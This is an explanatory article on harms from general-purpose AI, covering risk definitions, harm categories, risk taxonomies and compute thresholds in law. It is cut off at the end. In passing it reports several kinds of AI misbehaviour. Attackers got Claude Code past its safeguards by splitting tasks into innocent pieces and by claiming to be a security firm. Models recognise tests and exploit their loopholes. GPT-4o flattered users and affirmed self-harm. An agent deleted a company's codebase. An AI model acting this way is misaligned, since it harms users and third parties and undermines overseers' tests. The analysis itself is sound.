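# Harms from increasingly general AI systems and how their severity is ranked

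## What counts as harm from AI, and the four main categories

Harms from artificial intelligence (AI) are damage that AI systems cause, or help people to cause, to people, property, institutions or the environment. They range from an unfairly refused loan to a death, and can occur when a system fails or when it does what a criminal wants. Concern has grown since ChatGPT and similar systems came into wide use, because a system that can do many tasks can also contribute to many kinds of harm. Governments and companies cannot guard against everything at once, so many researchers are now trying to work out which harms are worst. They disagree, partly because there is little evidence and partly because they use the same words for different things.

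### Harm, risk and severity

The European Union's AI Act legally defines several of these words, and the European Commission lists the definitions on its *Article 3* page. Under the Act, a general-purpose AI model is one "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks", and a general-purpose AI system is a product that runs on such a model and can serve many purposes. ChatGPT is a general-purpose AI system, but a chess program is not. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science advised on by nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations, sets much the same boundary. It includes some programs that might seem specialised, such as AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of biological molecules, because researchers can adapt it to a variety of jobs.

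Harm is damage that has happened, and an analyst can call it harm from AI only after showing that AI played a part in it. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) requires four elements: an AI system, a person or thing that suffers, a harmful event, and a link between the system's behaviour and that event. The link is the hardest to show. If a child picks up a phone that contains an AI assistant and dials an expensive number at random, the AI had nothing to do with the bill. But a recruiting tool's output does cause harm when the tool uses applicants' names to decide whom to recommend and discriminates as a result.

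CSET also counts damage that has not happened yet as harm. It classifies harms as occurred, probable (a deployed system has a known flaw that could hurt someone soon), implied (a study gives reason to expect damage, but nobody has checked the systems in use) or speculative (no such system exists). Its example of a speculative harm is an AI system accidentally launching American nuclear weapons. In stricter usage, only the occurred ones are harms, and the other three kinds are risks.

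The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity, and Bengio and colleagues define it almost identically. Severity is how bad the harm would be if it happened, whatever its likelihood. Neither definition specifies how to combine the two, and the choice can change which harm ranks first. In an invented example, a fraud scheme has an even chance of costing a bank $1 million this year, and an attack on a national payment system has one chance in 2,000 of costing $1 billion. Multiplying probability by loss gives $500,000 for both. Ranking by severity alone puts the payment attack ahead by a factor of a thousand, while ranking by likelihood alone puts the fraud ahead by the same factor. Much of the disagreement over which AI harms come first is about how to weigh severity against likelihood.

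Sources also define "systemic risk" differently. Bengio and colleagues use it for risks that follow from the spread of AI through society and the economy, such as a fall in demand for junior writers. The AI Act uses it for large-scale risks that are specific to the most capable general-purpose models. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) notes that in finance it usually means the collapse of a whole financial system through linked failures. A devastating cyberattack that criminals carry out with a leading model could therefore count as a systemic risk under the AI Act but as misuse in Bengio and colleagues' international report.

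### Four things that AI can damage

One workable way to group harms from AI is by what they damage: national security, social ethics, property or personal safety. The EU's AI Act uses a similar division. It counts an AI failure as a "serious incident" if it leads to a death or serious damage to health, to serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, to a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or to serious harm to property or the environment. None of the four groups covers environmental harm well, such as the damage caused by data centres' electricity use.

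#### National security

Harms in this category damage a state's ability to defend itself, keep its secrets and govern. A model could help an untrained person develop a biological or chemical weapon. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule this out. A model can also find and exploit weaknesses in computer networks, or disrupt the government's work by fabricating a speech by an official.

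The documented case is an espionage campaign described in Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025). In September 2025, staff at the AI company noticed suspicious use of its programming agent, Claude Code. They concluded with high confidence that a Chinese state-sponsored group was using it against roughly thirty targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. A handful of the break-ins succeeded.

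The attackers chose the targets themselves and built software that passed the work to Claude in small pieces that each looked innocent alone. They told the model it was helping a legitimate security firm test defences. Claude mapped the targets' networks, wrote code to exploit the weaknesses it found, tried stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by intelligence value. In one typical sequence described in Anthropic's full report, the model worked for one to four hours while the human operator spent two to ten minutes, mostly reading its findings and approving the attack. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work over the whole campaign. It also made mistakes, claiming to have passwords that did not work and presenting public information as secret.

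Anthropic is the only source for most of this, and it can see only how people use its own models. It does not name the victims or estimate the monetary value of what the attackers took. The case is good evidence that a general-purpose system can carry out most of a spying operation, but it gives little basis for judging how severe the damage was, as is common with espionage.

#### Social ethics

Social ethics is the most loosely defined of the four categories. It covers rights, equal treatment, public trust and social order. AI can damage these by treating groups unequally, exposing or degrading individuals, or filling public debate with falsehoods.

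Of the four categories, discrimination has the longest record. According to CSET, journalists found in 2018 that the Dutch tax authority had been using a risk-prediction system that wrongly flagged thousands of families for childcare-benefit fraud. The authority stopped their payments and drove many of them into debt. The system treated a second nationality as a sign of high risk, so immigrant families faced a disproportionate share of the accusations. CSET separates the tangible harm (lost money) from the intangible harm (unequal treatment). In most attempts to add up AI harms, the tangible part is much easier to count.

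Some social harm has no identifiable victim. Uuk and colleagues cite the worry that subtle manipulation in political messages could change an election's result without violating any individual's rights. Such harm would be hard to bring before a court that requires a claimant, or to record in a database of incidents.

Unlike the Dutch program, which did one job, Grok does many. It is a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that also operates inside the social network X, where in late 2025 and early 2026 users could ask it to alter photographs of real people with a short text request. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, writes that users had it undress children and put them in sexualised positions, and that this produced at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok*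 reports at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days, a figure it credits to the New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. Vergnolle links to the same group for the 23,000 figure. Both figures count pictures, so they show how fast one tool can produce abusive material but not how many people it hurt or how badly.

Regulators treated the episode as harm already done. On 26 January 2026 the European Commission opened a formal investigation into whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of putting Grok on its platform (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). It said the risks "seem to have materialised", in a statement quoted in the Law Society of Ireland's *X faces probe over Grok roll-out in EU* (2026). Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom (2026), was still issuing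 updates on its own Grok investigation in October. An EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect in the first week of December 2026, though Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed a new rule or needed to enforce its existing ones.

Images like these also injure the people in them, so the case belongs partly under personal safety. Reuters' *EU investigates Musk's X over whether Grok breached rules* (2026) quotes the EU's technology chief calling them a "violent, unacceptable form of degradation". Knowing that a picture is fake does not undo the damage. Bengio and colleagues make this point about child abuse material in particular, where a label saying "AI-generated" solves nothing. They also cite a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries in which 2.2% said someone had made intimate images of them without their consent.

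#### Property

Property harm includes stolen money, ruined equipment, lost trade secrets and businesses that cannot operate. Fraud is a familiar cause, and AI can help by copying a voice or a face cheaply. People are poor at detecting these copies. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, listeners mistook cloned voices for the real speaker 80% of the time. An AI agent with access to accounts could also make trades or payments that nobody authorised.

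In early 2024 a finance employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, joined a video call with what looked like the firm's chief financial officer and several colleagues. Fraudsters had faked all of them with AI. The employee followed their instructions and transferred about HK$200 million (US$25 million) in fifteen payments. Hong Kong police described the fraud in February 2024 without naming the company, and Arup confirmed in May that it was the victim. Arup also said that nobody had broken into its computer systems. The fraudsters didn't need to, because the employee had the authority to send the money and believed the people on the call were real.

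CSET mentions a similar, earlier fraud from 2019, in which a deepfake cost a British company €220,000. Arup's loss was about a hundred times larger. Two cases don't establish a trend, and public records are probably a poor guide to the total because, as Bengio and colleagues note, firms and individuals often keep quiet about AI-enabled fraud out of embarrassment. Still, harms to property are easier to compare than harms in the other categories, since the damage can usually be measured in money.

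#### Personal safety

The last category covers death, physical injury and psychological injury. Physical harm is the easiest to trace. A self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 because its software struggled to classify jaywalkers as pedestrians and recognised the victim too late. Chatbots can also cause harm by giving dangerous medical advice, or when users become attached to them. Bengio and colleagues cite several studies in which products that developers had tuned for engagement fostered psychological dependence, and others in which chatbots encouraged dangerous behaviour. AI companion apps have tens of millions of users, and a small share of them show signs of growing loneliness and social withdrawal.

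The best-known cases of this sort concern Character.AI, a service where users talk with chatbots that play characters. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company in a federal court in Florida over the death of her 14-year-old son, who had killed himself that February after months of conversation with one of its bots. She alleges that the product's design drew children into emotional dependence and that the company did not protect them. Other families later sued too, including the parents of a 13-year-old girl in Colorado.

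A complaint is one side's account, and the causal claim in these cases is much harder to establish than in the Uber crash. CSET's fourth requirement is a link between the system's behaviour and the harm, and here that link depends on the state of mind of a child who may have had other troubles. Transcripts can show what the bot wrote, but not what would have happened without it. Still, children died, and any sensible scale of severity puts a death near the top, however uncertain its cause. Ranking only the cases with well-proven links will therefore tend to understate psychological harm, while including every allegation will overstate it.

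### Sorting by damage and sorting by cause

The four categories classify harms by the damage done. Many published schemes instead classify them by how the damage came about, so they can seem to compete with a damage-based list even though they classify something different. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Risk Repository*, found the terminology so inconsistent that they borrowed a phrase from psychology, the "jingle jangle" fallacies, for using one name for different risks or different names for the same risk. "Privacy", for example, can refer to a model leaking personal details from its training data or to freedom from government surveillance.

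Taiwan offers a clear example of sorting by damage. 數位發展部's *人工智慧風險分類框架* (2026), the AI risk classification framework that the island's Ministry of Digital Affairs issued on 7 July, names six interests that AI might seriously damage:

- national security
- people's fundamental rights
- safety of life
- property
- social order
- the ecological environment

Combining fundamental rights and social order as social ethics, and leaving out the environment, reduces the ministry's six interests to the four categories above. The ministry also lists twenty types of risk by origin, in three families: design defects in the AI system, problems in operation and in people's dealings with AI after release, and effects on social structure and the environment. An appendix sets the twenty types against the six interests in a grid and gives examples in many of the cells. In the row for fraud and deepfakes, for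 instance, a faked speech by an official goes under national security, intimate images shared without consent go under fundamental rights, and a large theft by deepfake goes under property. The Grok images and the Arup fraud would both fall in that row, in different columns. The framework covers only civilian uses and leaves military AI to defence law.

Bengio and colleagues sort harms by cause into three groups: misuse, malfunction and systemic risk. Misuse is when someone deliberately does harm with AI, and it covers criminal content, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. Malfunction is when a system fails or behaves in unexpected and harmful ways. It covers unreliable systems and loss of control, where systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. Systemic risk covers labour markets and human autonomy. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge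 that the groups overlap. For example, AI companions can create dependence, which they discuss under both manipulation, a type of misuse, and human autonomy, a systemic risk.

Their scheme also omits some harms because of a decision about scope, though a reader could mistake the omissions for judgements about importance. The 2026 edition covers only risks at the frontier of AI capability, so it drops bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impact, all of which the 2025 edition addressed. The Dutch benefits scandal would not fit naturally in it. Bengio and colleagues leave the omitted subjects to other bodies, including a United Nations scientific panel.

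The most complete inventory is the one by Slattery and colleagues, known as the MIT AI Risk Repository. They collected 1,725 risks from 74 earlier documents and classified them twice. Their Causal Taxonomy records whether a human or an AI system causes the risk, whether the outcome is intended, and whether it arises before or after release. Their Domain Taxonomy has seven domains and 24 subdomains:

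| Domain | Subdomains |
|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation; exposure to toxic content; unequal performance across groups |
| Privacy and security | Compromise of privacy; security vulnerabilities of AI systems and attacks on them |
| Misinformation | False or misleading information; pollution of the information ecosystem and loss of consensus reality |
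| Malicious actors and misuse | Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale; cyberattacks, weapon development or use, and mass harm; fraud, scams and targeted manipulation |
| Human-computer interaction | Overreliance and unsafe use; loss of human agency and autonomy |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Power centralisation and unfair distribution of benefits; inequality and decline in employment quality; economic and cultural devaluation of human effort; competitive dynamics; governance failure; environmental harm |
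| AI system safety, failures and limitations | AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human ones; dangerous capabilities; lack of capability or robustness; lack of transparency; AI welfare and rights; multi-agent risks |

Two subdomains have their numbers swapped in the live list on the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* page, so citing subdomains by name is safer than citing them by number.

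Only some of the domains classify risks by effect, although Slattery and colleagues present them all that way. "Environmental harm" is a kind of damage, but "malicious actors and misuse" describes who causes harm, and "lack of transparency" is a property of a system that may not hurt anyone. No domain is specifically for death, injury or loss of property, so someone who wants to know how many of the 1,725 risks could kill people would have to read the entries.

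The inventory is more useful for showing what other lists omit. The average framework in the collection covered 8 of the 24 subdomains, with a range of 1 to 20. Multi-agent risks, which arise when AI systems interact, appeared in 7% of frameworks. AI welfare, the possibility that AI systems could suffer, appeared in 3%.

Other schemes start from recorded cases. Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues (2024), in *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms*, drew on more than 1,500 incidents and issues to develop nine categories of harm with 69 subcategories. Volunteers tested the draft by separately labelling the same incidents, and the group revised its definitions where the labels differed. The group reports that direct and indirect harms are harder to tell apart than they first appear.

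### One attack, several categories

A hypothetical case shows the practical effect of these differences. A criminal gang uses a general-purpose AI system to write ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The ransomware locks a regional hospital's records, and the hospital shuts for four days. A patient in an ambulance dies during the longer drive to the next emergency department. The hospital loses income and spends heavily on repairs, and the gang publishes several thousand patient files to pressure the hospital to pay.

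| Scheme | What it sorts by | Where the attack falls |
|---|---|---|
| The four categories | Damage | Property (repairs, lost income), personal safety (the death) and social ethics (the exposed files); national security too, if a foreign state stood behind the gang |
| Taiwan's ministry | Cause and damage, in a grid | The row for cyberattacks, under property and safety of life |
| Bengio and colleagues | Cause | Misuse, under cyberattacks |
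| Slattery and colleagues, Causal Taxonomy | Cause | Human, intentional, after release |
| Slattery and colleagues, Domain Taxonomy | A mixture | "Cyberattacks, weapon development or use, and mass harm"; arguably "dangerous capabilities" as well, and fraud, which includes blackmail |

Taiwan's grid comes closest to describing the whole event, but the fit is loose. The ministry's property example for cyberattacks is ransomware that locks companies' operating assets on a large scale, which matches well. Its example under safety of life is an attacker who takes remote control of life-support equipment, whereas the patient in the ambulance died because the hospital could not admit them. The row has no example under fundamental rights, where the published files would go. The ministry says that its examples are only illustrations and that officials must judge each case, so an empty cell does not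 exclude any harm.

In a version of the story with no criminal, the hospital has put an AI agent in charge of maintaining its servers, and the agent deletes the patient records by mistake. The hospital closes for the same four days and the same patient dies. The harms stay in the same categories as before, except that no files are published. Bengio and colleagues, however, would class the event as a malfunction rather than misuse. They would also count part of it as systemic if the closure lasted four days because the staff had relied on AI for so long that nobody remembered how to work on paper.

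Classifying harms by cause helps people prevent the next closure, because safeguards against criminals do little about a careless agent. Severity depends on the damage, which is the same in both cases because the patient dies. Severity ratings become hard to interpret when people rate a category named for a cause. "Cyberattacks, weapon development or use, and mass harm" covers both a cheap piece of malware and a biological weapon, so two experts who give it different scores may simply have pictured different events. Totals also depend on how events are labelled, since a list that allows several labels per event will count the hospital closure two or three times, while a list with exclusive categories will count it once.

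Most of these schemes were not meant to rank risks. Slattery and colleagues say they could not capture how likely or severe the risks are. Uuk and colleagues, who found thirteen categories of systemic risk in the academic literature, list them alphabetically because their relative importance may change with time and context. Bengio and colleagues warn that including a risk in their report does not mean it is likely or severe. Taiwan's ministry does require a judgement of severity, because it classifies any application that could seriously damage one of the six interests as high-risk.

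## Why more general systems are thought to raise the stakes

Many researchers conclude that the potential for harm grows with generality, the breadth of tasks and settings in which a system performs competently. A chess program that fails loses a game, but a system that can write code, copy a voice, explain a laboratory method and keep a company's accounts could contribute to harm in all four categories, whether because it fails or because a criminal uses it. Researchers suggest five mechanisms for this, and the evidence for some is much better than for others.

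### More tasks, more possible misuses

Every skill a system gains is open to misuse, and skills also combine. Ten skills make 45 pairs, and a hundred make 4,950. Most pairs are no use to a criminal, but a few are very useful. In the espionage campaign that Anthropic uncovered, Claude handled most of the steps. A spy with narrow tools would have needed a separate tool for each step and someone to pass the results between them.

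Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, also trace the concern to the combination of properties in systems that work across many fields, communicate quickly, use outside tools, carry out long sequences of actions and run in many places at once. In their view, none of these properties is enough for a catastrophe on its own, but together they allow a local error or a crime to spread.

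A raw count of misuses exaggerates the danger. A model that learns to write limericks gains a skill but is no more dangerous. A new skill matters only if it lets people complete a harmful task they would otherwise have abandoned, and counting skills cannot identify which ones do.

### Tests cannot cover every use

The makers of a robotic lawn mower can list most of what it will meet, such as slopes, wet grass, a garden hose or a child's foot, but nobody can write such a list for a chatbot. Suppose a developer tests a chatbot on 3,000 requests drawn at random from real use and sees no harmful answers. The developer can then be about 95% confident that the true rate is below one in 1,000. At a rate just under that, a service that handles 100 million requests a day would still give nearly 100,000 harmful answers daily. Real tests offer less assurance than this, because people keep inventing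 new uses after the developer has drawn the sample.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) concludes that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability. The document came out of a May 2026 meeting with more than 100 participants from 13 countries. It adds that the worst behaviour testers find is only a lower bound on the worst a model can do. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI's tests reportedly missed how strongly GPT-4o flattered and agreed with people, and the model then affirmed some users' unhealthy behaviour, including self-harm. In one large competition, participants found more than 60,000 ways past the safeguards of 19 AI systems already on the market.

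Another difficulty is that capable models can sometimes recognise a test. Bengio and colleagues note in the international report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. Apollo Research, an evaluation group, examined Claude 4.6 and decided that its results were not reliable evidence of how the model would behave elsewhere, because the model so often remarked that it was probably being tested. This mechanism has the most direct evidence of the five, because developers have already encountered these failures while trying to prevent them.

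### Useful knowledge is also dangerous knowledge

Some laboratory protocols are useful for both medical research and harmful biological experiments. A developer who removes them from a model to stop attackers also withholds them from vaccine researchers. This problem hardly arises for a program that only plays chess, but it is unavoidable for a model meant to help any scientist who asks.

Developers can try "machine unlearning", which is extra training that suppresses what a model can do in a chosen field. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues report that it makes models safer but also removes some good uses, and is fragile. When anyone can download a model, a few hundred steps of further training can undo even methods designed to withstand it. Removing the dangerous text before training works better. In one experiment they cite, a model that had never seen text on biological hazards was more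 than ten times as resistant to learning the subject later as models treated after training.

Refusing dangerous requests doesn't fully prevent misuse, because people can split a harmful task into harmless-looking pieces, as the spies who used Claude did. A model given one piece at a time would have to refuse a lot of ordinary work to reliably stop them.

### One model behind many institutions

When many users rely on the same system, they can all fail together, which engineers call common-mode failure. Sienicki and Sienicki note that failures may become correlated if essential institutions share models or infrastructure.

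In a hypothetical country, 1,000 hospitals each run admissions and records on their own AI system. Each system has a 1% chance per year of failing badly enough to close its hospital, and the failures are independent. On average, 10 hospitals close each year, and more than 20 would close less than once in 500 years. Then all the hospitals switch to a single shared model, which also has a 1% chance per year of failing this badly. The average is still 10 closures a year, but now no hospitals close in 99 years out of 100, and all 1,000 close in the other year.

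| Arrangement | Average closures per year | Chance that 100 or more close | Chance that all 1,000 close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 independent systems | 10 | Practically zero | Practically zero |
| Ten models, each serving 100 hospitals | 10 | 9.6% | 1 in 10^20 |
| One shared model | 10 | 1% | 1% |

Although the averages are equal, closures do more harm when all the hospitals close at once, because ambulances can't take patients to another one. Suppose a closure causes one death if the neighbouring hospitals are open and five if they are not. The independent systems then cause about 10 deaths a year on average, and the shared model causes 50.

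A shared model may well be more reliable, however, since its supplier can afford more testing than any one hospital can. If its annual chance of failure fell to 0.1%, it would cause an average of five deaths a year, half as many as the independent systems, but any failure would still affect every hospital at once. Someone who ranks harms by their average would choose the shared model, but not someone who cares most about the worst case.

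Real systems fall between these extremes. Hospitals set up the same model differently and keep different backups, and a flaw may need an unusual input to trigger it. Narrow software can also cause common-mode failure. In July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted hospitals, airlines and banks. Generality widens the reach of such a failure because the same model may be used for hospital admissions, ambulance dispatch, banking and electricity supply. At least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week by early 2026, according to Bengio and colleagues.

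### Replacing people in many jobs at once

Earlier machines took over particular jobs, and the people who lost them could often move to others. A system that could do most office work would take over many of those other jobs at the same time. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) expect job losses as companies replace employees with AI agents. They also expect a wider economic divide between the people who create the technology and those who supplied its data, often without consenting.

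Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues describe a gradual loss of control, without any single dramatic event, as AI systems take on more economic, cultural and governmental influence. Some analysts rank this among the worst harms because people whose work nobody needs would lose much of their leverage over employers and governments.

This is the most speculative of the five mechanisms. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that handing work to machines does not by itself disempower anyone, because people may keep the right to decide, the option of replacing the system, and institutions that can reverse the arrangement. Anyone arguing that disempowerment would follow has to give a reason to expect all three to disappear, which nobody can observe in advance.

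### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

In the Singapore Consensus, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues describe AI systems by their autonomy (how independently they act), generality (how broad their scope is) and intelligence (how competent they are at a task). In their account, risks generally rise with each, and systems high in all three are the hardest to control. They also describe artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most cognitive work as well as people can, as high in all three.

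| System | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures | Low | Low | High |
| Robotic lawn mower | High | Low | Low |
| Hypothetical self-driving car, better than any human driver | High | Low | High |
| AGI | High | High | High |

A robotic lawn mower works for hours without supervision, but it is easy to control because it understands little and does only one job. A self-driving car that acts alone and drives better than any human is more capable, but Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues still consider the risk of losing control of it negligible because it can only drive. It could not copy itself to a rented server or persuade an engineer not to switch it off.

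These examples support a claim only about loss of control, and they don't show that narrow systems are safe. The Uber car that killed a pedestrian posed no threat of takeover, and a fleet of excellent self-driving cars with one shared fault could kill many people without posing one either.

The theory also doesn't specify how the three properties combine. Suppose the car scores 0.9 out of 1 for autonomy, 0.9 for intelligence and 0.1 for generality. Averaging them gives 0.63, which looks alarming, while multiplying them gives 0.08, which is close to the Singapore group's verdict of negligible risk. Their reasoning about control therefore resembles multiplication, in which one low score keeps the result low. Multiplication fails for misuse, because a person can supply the autonomy that a system lacks. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly reject multiplying risk factors as a universal rule, because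 people can do severe harm with systems that have little autonomy.

It is also hard to score how general a real system is. The Singapore group treats AlphaFold as narrow, while the International AI Safety Report counts a later version, AlphaFold 3, as general-purpose. Intelligence is no easier to score, although China already uses a "level of intelligence" to grade AI risks.

Mitchell and colleagues focus mainly on autonomy, which they rank on a five-level scale by how much control the user gives up. At the lowest level, a model produces text that has no effect on what the program does next. At higher levels it chooses which tools to use and when to stop, and at the top it writes and runs new code. They conclude that risk to people rises with each level and that nobody should build systems at the top one. They list versatility, which is close to what others call generality, separately as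 one of the functions that agents may have. But autonomy and versatility are hard to separate at the top level, because a system that can write and run any program is no longer confined to the tasks its makers planned.

The Singapore account is useful in practice because developers can target whichever property is easiest to reduce. Sandboxing confines an agent to a closed environment and so limits its autonomy. In July 2025 an agent deleted a software company's entire codebase, an accident that a sandbox could have contained. Machine unlearning limits generality by removing a model's knowledge of a dangerous field. Many requests, such as summarising a document, don't need the most intelligent model, so a company can send them to a weaker one.

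### Narrow tools, open access and better defences

Some narrow AI systems may be riskier than more general ones. A biological design tool only proposes new proteins or genetic sequences, yet a hostile expert might get more from it than from any chatbot. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, would put systems specialised for biological design, defence or the control of critical infrastructure under stricter rules than general-purpose systems of equal capability. They argue that the same capability has worse possible consequences in those fields. Making such a system easy to control does not remove the danger, because its user may want to build a weapon.

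A defender of the generality argument can reply that the user of a narrow tool still has to choose a goal, understand the output and make the product in a laboratory, and few people can do all three. A general assistant could explain the output to a novice, help when an experiment fails, or operate the design tool itself. This reply is reasonable, but it implies that the two systems are dangerous together, so it does not justify exempting the narrow one. Toh and Jain argue from the possible consequences in each field and do not measure them.

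Critics also object that access can matter more than capability. Two copies of the same model are equally general, but one can be much more dangerous than the other. If a company runs the model on its own servers, it can watch for abuse, update the safeguards and cut off a customer. Once people have downloaded the model, the company can't do any of this with their copies. Researchers removed the safety training from Llama 2-Chat 70B, a downloadable Meta model, for less than $200 of computing. Toh and Jain cite this work and propose deciding how capable a system may be separately from who may use it.

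Deployment also matters. The Dutch tax authority's program did only one job, but officials let its output decide who kept their benefits. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that even limited systems can be hard to control at sufficient scale, or when people connect them to important decisions. They reject the simple rule that more capable AI is more dangerous.

However, access matters only if the system can use it. A chess program with full access to a hospital's servers would still only play chess. Generality also gives people a reason to grant access. A company connects an assistant to its email, files and bank accounts because the assistant can use all of them. Generality and access therefore tend to grow together, which makes it hard to measure how much of the danger comes from each.

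Open access also has a safety benefit. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues note that models with downloadable weights (the numbers a model learns in training) distribute power and reduce single points of failure. In the hospital example, 1,000 hospitals running their own downloaded copies could keep using the model if the supplier went bankrupt or botched an update to its servers, but they would all still be exposed to a flaw in the model itself, since every copy would contain it.

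The remaining objection is that generality helps defenders too. When OpenAI announced strong results for its o3 model in December 2024, Bengio observed in *International AI Safety Report* (2025) that earlier advances in science and programming had produced more evidence of cyber and biological risks, but that o3's abilities could also help protect against misuse and malfunctions. By 2026 there was evidence of this benefit in computer security. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues report that new models had abruptly increased the number of real vulnerabilities found in some critical software by more than 1,000%. A general model suits this work well because it can find a flaw, write the repair and explain it to the people who must install it.

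However, finding a flaw protects people only once they install the repair, and an attacker needs only one hospital that hasn't. Whether attackers or defenders benefit may depend on timing. The Singapore group estimates that downloadable models are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. If developers give defenders early access to a powerful closed model, defenders have roughly that long to make repairs before anyone can download something similar. Quick repairs are harder in biology, because developing and distributing a vaccine takes far longer than updating software. Generality could therefore reduce the danger in one field while increasing it in another.

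### Generality as a number in law

Lawmakers need a rule that a company can apply before it releases a model, and preferably before it trains one. They usually base the rule on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. A common rule of thumb is that training compute equals six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text. A model with 100 billion parameters and 17 trillion tokens needs 6 × 10^11 × 1.7 × 10^13 operations, or just over 10^25.

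The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. A company can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk. A 2023 US executive order set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations, but President Trump later revoked the order.

*California SB 53* (2025) also uses a threshold of 10^26 operations. It defines a "foundation model" as one trained on a broad data set, designed for "generality of output" and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. A foundation model becomes a "frontier model" if its training exceeded the threshold, counting any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by reward). Developers of frontier models must publish a report on each new one. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also explain how they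 assess catastrophic risk, which the law defines by numbers of casualties and dollars of damage.

Both laws define generality in words and use a computation threshold as a proxy for capability. A biological design tool could fall outside the laws on both criteria, because it does one job and may need comparatively little computation. California's legislators acknowledged part of this gap in the law's text, which says that models behind the frontier may also pose significant catastrophic risk in future and may need further legislation.

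A fixed compute threshold also becomes outdated as training methods improve. Suppose better methods cut the computation needed for a given capability to a third each year. A model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years, which is far below California's threshold, without being less dangerous. Toh and Jain call training compute a coarse measure for this reason. In their scheme, it can move a model into a stricter tier but is not evidence that a model belongs in a looser one.

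In December 2026, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, published data on the training of the company's models in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier of AI capability, used fewer than 10^26 operations, according to the account of his statement in Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). A LessWrong user, backslashN (2026), adds in *backslashN's Shortform* that Anthropic's total includes reinforcement learning, so it is comparable with California's.

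The threshold still has some use. Another LessWrong user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that the statement covers only "most" models, so the strongest ones, Mythos and Fable, may have used more, in which case California would still count them as frontier models. But a law aimed at the frontier may miss most of the models a leading company released this year, and it would not cover any developer that trained only efficient models. backslashN also sees a problem for proposed international agreements, because many depend on monitoring large computing clusters.

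Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that a training-compute threshold of 10^26 FLOPs alone could miss capable models, and that the company had recommended 10^25 since June, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology news site IT之家. He expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers, since the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do. California may also update the definition, because its Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to do so.

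Lowering the compute threshold would help for a while, but as training became more efficient, capable models would again fall below it. One alternative is to measure the result of training. Kaplan discusses basing shared limits between companies on "pretraining loss", which reflects how well a model can compress text after the first stage of training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed such limits a month earlier. Unlike compute, loss accounts for gains in training efficiency, but it does not capture the later reinforcement learning that teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. Bengio and colleagues report that recent gains in capability increasingly come from techniques applied after initial training.

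Toh and Jain would rely mainly on tests of dangerous capabilities to decide which models belong in the strictest tier. Such tests measure the danger more directly than operations or loss can. A model that fails one needs restrictions, but because these systems are so general, a model that passes may still have a dangerous ability that nobody thought to test.

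## How severity is measured and graded

Compute thresholds and capability tests sort models by what they can do. Analysts who want to compare harms need a single scale that covers a theft, a death and a rigged election. Any such scale implies how many dollars lost or rights violated are as bad as a death, although its designers don't always state this.

### A five-level scale for ten kinds of harm

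*Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) presents CSET's framework for identifying AI harm but leaves severity to later work. One severity scale has since used the framework's categories. The people who labelled incidents for Hoffmann and Frase often disagreed about whether an intangible harm had occurred. For example, at a Scottish football match in 2020, an AI camera kept mistaking a referee's bald head for the ball and missed the play. Some people would consider this distressing for the referee, while others would see only a poor broadcast.

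Mylius (2025), in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, added five levels of severity to ten categories based on CSET's, in order to rate entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported cases. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, drew on both for a survey in which 272 experts judged future harms. MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, publishes the survey's version in full. Four of its ten categories run as follows:

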